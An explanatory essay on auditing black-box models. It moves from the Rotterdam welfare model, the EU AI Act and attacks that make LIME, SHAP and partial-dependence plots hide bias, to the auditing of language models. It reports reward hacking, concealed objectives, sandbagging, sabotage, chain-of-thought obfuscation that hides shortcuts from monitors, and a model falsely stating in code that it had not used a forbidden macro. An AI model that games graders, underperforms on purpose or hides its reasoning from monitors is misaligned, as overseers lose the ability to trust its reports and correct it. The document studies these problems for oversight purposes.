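The journalists' tests show that the model used sex and language, but not that it overestimated the risk for women or for people with poor Dutch. To check that, they would have needed the missing labels, preferably for a random sample of recipients. Changing one variable can also produce unrealistic profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

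Little of this required white-box access. The journalists had the whole model, but their main tests used only its outputs. They found other problems in the documents and data, including the lack of young people and a script for detecting bias that the city confirmed it had not used. The most important thing they lacked was the outcomes, which access to the model does not provide.

Rotterdam stopped using the model in mid-2021, before the journalists' review, so the review did not cause that decision. A WIRED story attributes it to the external auditors' findings. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had found bias, which the city could not remove even after changing the variables four times. Both the audit and the tests may have contributed.

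The city accepted all six of the court of audit's recommendations, and in July 2021 it set out plans for an algorithm expert and an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). A later audit was much milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. The city also accepted the journalists' overall findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. But it would not share details of the replacement model it was developing.

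The Netherlands Court of Audit found problems at other Dutch authorities too, but it also warned that withdrawing an algorithm carries risks (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). When the Social Insurance Bank stopped assessing applications for personal budgets with an algorithm, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

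### Legal duties and powers in December 2026

Much of the EU's AI Act now applies, but an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems. The amending law is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). As amended, *Article 113* of the AI Act keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, but the main requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, confirms.

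Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article does not prescribe a method. The article applies from August 2026, but the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect before then. In the meantime, a refused loan applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on data protection law.

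Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must show through a **conformity assessment** that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of credit-scoring systems carry out this assessment themselves, and independent "notified bodies" are involved mainly for some biometric systems and regulated products. Systems that follow official harmonised standards are presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared.

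**General-purpose models.** The Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so it is not limited to black-box testing. Developers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

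In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued non-binding guidance on bank models in 2026. It recommends that banks have independent checks but does not give refused applicants a right to an explanation.

### A record that outsiders can inspect

Each new reviewer often has to start from nothing, even if others have already examined the same model. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, propose a permanent record that developers, users and auditors can all consult. It has five parts:

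- a store of observations, meaning inputs and the model's outputs for them, plus other measurements such as attributions;
- a chosen type of readable model;
- procedures for building such a model and updating it;
- a surrogate of this type that agrees with every stored observation;
- documentation that allows an outsider to audit and maintain the record.

The idea comes from constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science that Bas van Fraassen developed. On this view, a good theory must agree with everything people can observe but need not be true about what they can't observe. Similarly, the surrogate must match the model's recorded behaviour but is not meant to describe its hidden reasoning.

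This standard is stricter than the usual one for global surrogates, which tolerates some errors. The surrogate that wrongly refuses everyone with a blank income field would have to be corrected as soon as one such applicant entered the record, but until then it could still miss the rule.

Müller and colleagues demonstrate the proposal on a neural network that sorts abalones, a type of sea snail, into three classes from seven measurements. For each animal, LIME selects up to three features that count most in favour of the predicted class. The surrogate consists of boxes, each of which gives a range for every selected feature and one class. When a new observation arrives, the update rule works as follows:

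1. If LIME selects a combination of features that is not yet in the record, create a new box for it.
2. If the combination exists but the observation is outside all of its boxes, try to enlarge a box of the right class without creating a conflict. Otherwise create a new box.
3. If the observation is inside a box of the wrong class, dissolve that box and distribute its observations among other boxes, old or new.

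Sometimes two observations have identical values for the selected features but belong to different classes. The algorithm then allows one more feature per box and rebuilds the surrogate from all the stored observations.

The final record covers 4,177 observations with only 20 boxes, and 187 observations (4.5%) triggered an update. The other 95.5% already fitted the record when they arrived, which is some evidence that the surrogate can also predict new cases.

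However, much of this success may be due to LIME. The 20 boxes are spread over 16 combinations of features, so at least 12 combinations have only one box. For these, knowing which features LIME selected is enough to determine the class, whatever their values within the box. LIME's selection can also change from one run to the next. The record does not replace access to the model, because to look up a new animal, a reviewer has to run LIME on the original network, which in this set-up means testing 5,000 altered copies of the animal's data.

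The proposal also assumes that the model never changes. After retraining, the stored inputs remain useful, but someone has to recompute the outputs and attributions and build a new surrogate. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, so it would have needed a new record each time. It would also have had to decide how long it could lawfully keep welfare recipients' data in the record. Outsiders would still have had to check that the stored outputs came from the model in use.

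## Can a reviewer verify explanations supplied by the developer?

Reviewers who cannot run a model themselves often have to rely on explanations from its developer. For example, under guidelines for insurance regulators in the United States, insurers that set prices with tree-based models are expected to supply plots of how each feature affects the predictions, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) report in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*. An insurer whose prices depend on an improper factor has a reason to submit plots that hide it.

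*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls a situation adversarial when the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have conflicting interests. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank that has refused a loan does not, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision. Many explanations of the same decision are equally defensible, so the bank can choose the one that suits it without lying.

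### What the developer controls

Bordt and colleagues identify four things that the developer can choose: the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data.

**Method and settings.** Different methods often disagree about the same prediction, and even a single method can give the developer many explanations to choose from. For a German credit dataset with 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. A bank could mention one that involves savings and leave out one that involves sex. It could also choose settings that affect the explanation, such as the width of LIME's neighbourhood.

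A bank with several equally accurate models can pick the one with the most convenient explanations. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their Shapley values could differ even where the predictions agreed. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted model also worked for a logistic regression.

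Suppose a loan model adds 10 points to women's risk scores. A woman's sex contributes +5 to her score if the reference dataset is half women, but 0 if it contains only women. Both calculations are correct, but the second hides the discrimination.

### Harmless explanations of biased models

A developer can also build a model so that its explanations mislead. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) started with classifiers that based every decision on race or sex alone. They then altered the classifiers to make the explanations look harmless, and counted how often the explanations no longer ranked the sensitive feature as most important.

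| Data | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers altered to mislead LIME made the same decisions as the originals in every test case, while those altered to mislead SHAP changed between 9% and 25% of the decisions. With another version of the manipulation, the success rate against SHAP fell to about 70% on the first two datasets. The paper's introduction says that neither method flagged the sensitive feature for any test case, which is too strong given these results.

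This manipulation is possible because both methods run the model on artificial variations of a person's data, many of which resemble no real person. The developer can therefore influence the explanation with little or no effect on decisions about real people.

Partial-dependence profiles have the same weakness. Xin and colleagues altered models to produce nearly flat profiles for drivers' age in predicting insurance claims, and for age and race in predicting repeat offending, while keeping most of the original predictions. Even in simulated data with correlations of only 0.3 between features, the altered models kept 92% of the predictions on average. Permutation importance became misleading too, because a feature with no effect on the outcome now seemed important.

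Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, manipulated partial dependence profiles by changing only the data used to compute them. On heart disease data, they could move the profile for age by 2 on their scale for a linear model, 20 for a random forest, 501 for a neural network and 798 for a single decision tree. They conclude that complex models are more vulnerable, but the result for the single tree suggests that complexity is only part of the reason. If a company supplies both the plot and the data, recomputing the plot will not expose this manipulation. The reviewer would have to compare the data with an independent sample.

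In all three studies, the researchers created the manipulated models or data themselves. They give no evidence of how often companies do this.

### Are explanations from an opponent worthless?

Bordt and colleagues argue that a reviewer can check whether an explanation is consistent with the model, but not whether it gives the true reason for a decision, because a complicated model has no single true reason. People want explanations in order to decide whether to trust a system, to contest a decision or to do better next time, and a false explanation helps with none of these. Checking consistency also requires permission to query the model, and a reviewer who has that permission can test the decisions directly and ignore the explanation.

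With full access to the code and training data, the examiner could detect deliberate manipulation but still could not show that one reasonable method or model is right and another wrong. If a society wants to leave the bank no discretion, Bordt and colleagues see no alternative to banning black boxes in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained models. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this.

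*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that post hoc explanations cannot help people contest decisions, because such explanations have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output.

Anyone who can query the model can verify a counterfactual explanation. If a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan with 4,000 euros less debt, a reviewer can enter the lower debt and see whether the model approves the loan. The bank may still have chosen this explanation from many true ones. Disagreement between methods does not show that their explanations are false, either. A regulator could also prescribe the method, its settings and the reference data, so that the bank could choose only the model.

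The argument that explanations are redundant is stronger, but it applies only to explanations that the developer supplies. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, but they think it matters that the examiner designs and runs them, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's welfare model. An explanation is not redundant for most applicants, because they can't query the bank's model. Even a selective explanation may show them that the bank has recorded the wrong income.

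### How much data would a check need?

Applicants who cannot query the model could pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how many decisions and explanations the applicants would need.

A local explanation for a person *x* can be defined as a region *R* that contains *x* and a simple classifier *g* that is supposed to imitate the model *f* within *R*. For example, a bank might say that it refuses everyone with an income below 25,000 euros and debts above 20,000 euros. Here *R* contains all such applicants, and *g* always outputs "refuse". For LIME and gradient methods, *R* is a neighbourhood of *x*, and *g* is linear.

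The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation is wrong:

*L*(*x*) = P( *g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′), given that *x*′ is in *R* ).

If the bank approves 10 of every 100 applicants in the region, the local loss is 10%. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable local loss, γ, and wants to know how many explanations reach or exceed it. This share is the explainability loss:

*L*(γ) = P( *L*(*x*) ≥ γ ).

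The researchers prefer this to an average because a few terrible explanations and many mediocre ones can have the same average.

The auditor sees a random sample of *n* people, the model's decision about each and the explanation each received, but cannot submit queries. To check one person's explanation, the auditor therefore needs other people from the sample in the same region. The locality, λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region.

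Suppose there are 20 independent features, each uniformly distributed, and every region spans half the range of each feature. This sounds generous, but the share of people in such a region is

λ = (½)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

or about one in a million. With 10,000 applicants, the chance that a given region contains even one other applicant is about 1%. To find 30 others in it, the auditor would need about 31 million applicants. Until then, the bank could say almost anything about the region without anyone being able to contradict it.

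An auditor might hope to combine weak evidence from many regions. With 10,000 applicants, there would be about 95 cases in which one applicant falls into another's region. The paper's lower bound shows that combining such evidence cannot always help. Let ε be the permitted error, both in the estimated share and, relative to its size, in γ. For every auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third if

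*n* ≤ *c*₀ / ( ε λ^(1 − *c*₁ε) ),

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ are constants. For small ε, the necessary number of people therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The proof constructs models that an auditor cannot tell apart without seeing enough people from the same region.

The upper bound shows that auditing is possible when regions are large. The auditor splits the sample in two and uses one half to check the explanations given to the other. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, this requires

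1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²)

people. If an explanation restricts only three of the 20 features to half their range and leaves the others free, λ is ⅛, and 240 applicants would on average put 30 in the region. Short rules about a few features are therefore much easier to audit than explanations that hold only for people who are similar in every respect.

An explanation may be accurate only within a tiny region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model gives one label to the middle sphere and another to the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation within a ball is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data. In 20 dimensions, that is less than a billionth. They expect image explanations to be just as local, since a heat map for one photograph provides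 little information about any other.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to Shapley values, one of the most popular methods, because they do not specify a region or a simple classifier. This does not mean that Shapley values are easier to audit. The theorem also assumes that at least one feature varies continuously, so it does not apply to tables with only yes-or-no answers.

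The lower bound concerns the worst case, and its constants are weak. With the constants from the proof and an ε of 1%, it rules out only samples of up to about 13,000 people in the example with 20 features, and many banks have more customers than that. With 40 features, the figure rises to about 4.6 billion. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against auditing explanations this way when there are many features, but weaker evidence when there are few.

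Even a successful audit would show only that the explainability loss is low, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat as necessary for trust but not sufficient. A bank could truthfully attribute refusals to low income without mentioning that it also refuses women with high incomes.

The most important assumption is that the auditor's access is restricted. An auditor who may query the model can create 100 artificial applicants within a region and estimate the local loss with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, however many features there are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore see giving auditors more access as the only way forward. But the model may treat artificial applicants differently from real ones, which is the problem that Slack and colleagues exploited.

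### Possible remedies

When reviewers run their own explanations, the developer no longer chooses the method, settings or reference data. This is an improvement, but Slack and colleagues assumed that regulators would run their own explanations, and their classifiers still misled LIME and SHAP. Changing LIME's neighbourhood width or distance measure did not help. Switching from LIME to SHAP did, because classifiers built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP. Reviewers should therefore use several methods and not announce them beforehand. Researchers have also proposed methods designed to resist such attacks, including *SHLIME* (2025).

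Examining decisions about real people is safer still. The original classifiers in these experiments used only race or sex, so comparing decisions between groups would have exposed them. The altered versions decided most cases the same way. For partial dependence, Xin and colleagues recommend plotting the individual profiles behind the average. In their example, this revealed the manipulation only when they showed all the profiles, because curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles concealed most of it. They advise against using partial-dependence profiles to show that a model is fair.

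Reviewers need the code and development records to find out whether a misleading explanation is deliberate. Cen and Alur point out that black-box audits reveal nothing about developers' intentions.

Cryptography may help where a company refuses to reveal its model. In *ExpProof* (2025), the company first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights and the explanation's settings without revealing the weights. With each explanation, the company then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify that the company applied the agreed method to the committed model, again without seeing the weights.

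Such proofs would prevent a bank from inventing explanations or changing the settings for a single applicant. They would also stop the bank from showing reviewers one model and using another for customers, if both groups checked the proofs. But they cannot show that the model is fair or the explanation method suitable. If a bank commits to a model built to mislead LIME, it can still prove that it computed LIME's misleading explanation as agreed. The proofs therefore cannot replace tests of the model's decisions.

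### When training changes the explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The developer influences this text through training, sometimes unintentionally, which matters because a reviewer may be tempted to read it as an explanation. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a training run that graded the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Google measured how often the model took shortcuts, meaning that it got a good grade without properly doing the task.

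During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions reflect the true number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A reviewer who only searched the reasoning for such terms would have concluded that the model was improving.

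In a comparable run that left the reasoning out of the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that grading the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had already examined this risk at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

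Training may make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence even if the developer never grades the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on small artificial tasks, found that penalising a behaviour only in the final answer can also remove it from the reasoning. A reviewer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know what the developer rewarded and penalised during training, and the reviewer cannot learn this from the reasoning itself.

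## How well do explanation methods work in audits of language models?

Because a language model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence, auditors also question the model in unusual ways, search its training data and examine its internal features. Researchers test these methods in auditing games. A red team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, a blue team investigates the model to work out what the behaviour is, and the red team grades the blue team's answer. These games resemble the tests with planted faults in image classifiers, but they are harder because the blue team has to identify the problem, not just detect that there is one.

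### Four teams and one model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of human judges. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. It taught the target about these errors and trained it to exploit most of them without disclosing why. The target also exploited errors left out of this training, so it seemed to have learned a general objective to do whatever reward models score highly.

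Each blue team had to explain why the model ended poems with verses about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause.

| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and training data | a sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights and training data | autoencoder features and questioning | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | questioning, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
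| 4 | queries only | none | over 70 |

All three successful teams found the documents about reward models, which were about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in one part of the training data. They could then easily get the full list of errors by reading the documents or asking the model. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

Team 3 used the model only through queries, although it had the weights, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the training data. It wrote the first words of the model's answer, phrased as the model's private note about what not to mention, and let the model continue. With one such opening, 11% of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them. Team 3 planned to search the data for these terms, but it found the relevant documents slightly earlier through a coincidence of invented names in them.

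Team 1's quick success with a sparse autoencoder is weak evidence that the autoencoder extracted hidden knowledge from the target model. A single researcher entered a sentence about an AI model with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one was found that responded to texts about reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues later found a planted document without using the target model. They searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the same sentence, and one of the planted documents ranked 20th.

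The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the search started from an example of the behaviour. Searching the data for texts similar to a recipe with misplaced chocolate usually failed, while features for reward-model errors were active when the model processed such examples. But the researchers already knew the answer when they made this comparison, and a blue team might not have recognised the right feature.

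The game had only four teams, which differed in size and background, so its results cannot be used to rank the methods. It was also unusually easy for teams with the data, because a few documents stated the cause of the behaviour outright.

### Replaying the game

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar target from Llama 3.3 70B. Two ways of questioning the original target had produced relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but they produced almost none from the new one. One autoencoder feature was active when the new model exploited various reward-model errors, even though the autoencoder's training had not included the planted documents. In Llama before this training, the feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, such as chemistry, so a blue team could easily have dismissed it,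 but the researchers did not run a game to test this.

In 2026, Anthropic repeated the game with an automated auditor and a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. In this tool, one language model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

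Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with natural language autoencoders, but no access to training data, identified the root cause of the model's behavior in 12–15% of runs. Without them, it succeeded in less than 3%, even when it had other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, probably because the ones tested were trained on general text that did not include the planted documents.

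The auditor did better with only the early training data, which contained the planted documents, than with all the data. Given all the data, it mostly searched the later part, apparently because it expected misbehaviour to come from later training. With only the early data, a plain text search was enough, and the new tool added nothing.

### AuditBench

A game with one target model cannot show whether a method works in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) and two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

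The investigator is also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It chats with the target, uses its additional tool if it has one, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checks whether any of them is right. The researchers tested 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 that each added a tool, and ran each one 16 times on every target.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
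|---|---|
| none | 35.5% |
| text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| answers with a prescribed beginning, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| any of these three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| reports from Petri, an automated behaviour test | 30.9% |
| activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text instead of answering in a chat. The helper model writes many different inputs, runs the target on each one and returns the results to the investigator.

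Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit for any type of target, although they helped in individual cases. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. However, three other tools raised the number of successful runs to 14 or 15.

Results also depended heavily on how the target was trained. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models with the stronger training against disclosure, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, which learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Text completion with a helper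 model led mainly because it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents.

These success rates are generous because the investigator gets ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones. Every target also has a planted behaviour, so AuditBench does not measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a normal model.

A white-box tool has since achieved a similar score. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train a small add-on to a model's weights. With the add-on, a model describes what it has learned. An investigator using this tool succeeded on AuditBench in 59% of runs. The paper puts the next-best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be as small as one point. The add-on may also be unreliable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with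 Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested seven hidden behaviours and found success rates from near-perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the target had learned it.

### When the investigator does not use the evidence

Some tools in AuditBench produced relevant evidence, but the investigator still gave the wrong answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

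First, the investigator often neglected a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs where it had text completion without a helper model, it never used text completion. When it could set the opening words of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

Tools could also distract the investigator. After reading Petri's reports, it asked the target roughly a third as many questions as it did with chat alone, and many of those followed up on Petri's suggestions. Shifting activations towards honesty often made targets describe faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

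Even when it had good evidence, the investigator could fail to form the right hypothesis. One target wrote programs that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. An autoencoder found active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating.

People have similar difficulties. The practitioners debugging the bird classifier, for example, settled on one suspicion and stopped looking for others. If we test only whether a tool's output contains the answer, we will therefore overestimate the tool's value in an audit. Part of the gap between having the answer in the output and finding it may be specific to this investigator, and a more capable model might use the same tools better. The helper model narrows the gap by trying many inputs itself, so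 the investigator doesn't have to think of them.

### Hidden abilities and open sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a game about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. Sandbagging matters because governments use such tests to judge how dangerous a model is. A red team trained five models, some that underperformed and some that were decoys, and a blue team tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

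Black-box methods had very little success, because the red team could make a strong model closely imitate a weak one. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, were somewhat effective at first. The red team then added distracting behaviours that caused false alarms, and the blue team lost confidence in the probes.

Further training on a single correct example from the test in question restored the full performance of sandbagging models in every case. However, training on such examples also improved normal models, so an improvement was not proof of sandbagging. Further training is therefore better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, and it is hard to apply to open-ended tasks that have no perfect answer to demonstrate. The Institute points out that the promising methods need more access than external evaluators often receive.

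Introspection adapters later gave a weak signal for two of these models. Shenoy and colleagues report that 33.0% of the models' self-descriptions mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. But the descriptions did not identify the specific behaviour, and 15.8% is a high false-alarm rate.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested its own procedure for reviewing models before release, as described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at the company and added two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, which had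 a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing.

On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always noted the sabotage in its summaries of single conversations, but this evidence was not visible in the overall report or the average scores. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

This result is stronger evidence for carefully reading a model's behaviour than for explaining its internals. It also applies only to open sabotage, since the researchers had not trained the sabotaging models to avoid detection. A model that did slightly worse work than it could, in ways that looked like ordinary mistakes, would be much harder to catch.

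### Reviews before release

Anthropic has used explanation methods in several reviews of its own models. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reports experimenting with sparse autoencoder features, graphs of how features influence one another, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The company also used natural language autoencoders in this review and in its review of Claude Mythos Preview.

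The most convincing example involves a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. Researchers therefore suspected that the training data included questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The tool may not have been necessary, because searching the training data for questions and answers in different languages might have found the same examples.

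Descriptions of a model's motives are harder to confirm. During training, Mythos Preview used a macro, a type of shortcut in code, although its instructions forbade this. It then added a line to the program stating that it had used none. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. Anyone can read the false statement in the program, but there is no record of the model's reasons to compare with the descriptions.

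The company also looked for signs that models treat a situation as a test, since they might behave differently in real use. The descriptions contained such signs in 16% of the transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test in the coding transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using these figures only for comparisons. They checked just 50 positions in each transcript, and in another test this method found fewer signs than the model's own text contained.

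Explanations from natural language autoencoders also contain many false claims about the text a model has read. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur at several positions are more likely to be true. The method takes too much compute to run on every token of a long transcript.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that extra training on a small model, Qwen3-8B, reduced the number of false claims. But none of the paper's changes made the descriptions much better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The paper also cites a study in which several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than transcripts alone for predicting whether a prompt change would alter a model's behaviour.

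Outsiders have questioned how much these reviews establish. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's review of a later model underestimated how often the model recognised that it was being tested. The paper also objects that most of the evaluating models came from the same family as the model they reviewed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

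Auditing games need a planted behaviour because someone has to know the right answer, but a planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one. Narrow additional training tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations, while a natural fault may come from many scattered influences in the training data. The investigators in AuditBench also know that there is something to find. But the red teams trained their models to hide the behaviour, which makes it harder to find than an accidental fault that isn't hidden. Success rates from games are therefore poor estimates of the success rate in real reviews, and could be too high or too low.

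Shenoy and colleagues found some direct evidence that older behaviours are harder to detect. When they planted two behaviours after training the introspection adapter, it reported them in 22% and 26% of responses. When the base model had the same behaviours throughout the adapter's training, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. A fault from a model's original training would also be present throughout the adapter's training.

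Researchers have begun to test methods on behaviours they did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses models with built-in censorship. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues give a model a small amount of training on examples of a suspected behaviour, adjusting only a few parameters. The model's response to this training can show whether it already had the behaviour. The method worked on planted behaviours and found natural ones in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. But the auditor must already suspect the behaviour to supply the examples, and the researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

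### Is white-box access still worth having?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need white-box access. AuditBench seems to weaken that argument, because its three best tools used only the target model's outputs and most white-box tools added little. A reviewer with a limited budget should probably start with a large and varied set of prompts.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of access. The black-box tools were no better than ordinary chat until a helper model wrote varied inputs for them. Several white-box tools, including the sparse autoencoders, analysed the target's activations on 50 fixed, general prompts and might have done better with more varied ones. Some of the black-box tools also need more than a chat window, because the reviewer has to control how the prompt is formatted or how the answer begins.

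Black-box methods can also fail completely when a behaviour is narrow. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested five techniques on models trained to favour one party under certain conditions. The techniques detected the loyalty in 0% of cases, even when the auditors knew the conditions that activated it. Detection rose modestly once the auditors knew whom the model favoured, but a real auditor would be trying to find that out.

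AuditBench also did not test access to the original training data, which seems to have been the most important advantage in the 2025 game. A reviewer who has the weights can still run every black-box test. The investigator's false leads are a reason to select tools carefully, but a reviewer can ignore an unhelpful tool. Reviewers need the weights to try introspection adapters or to retrain a model that may be sandbagging.
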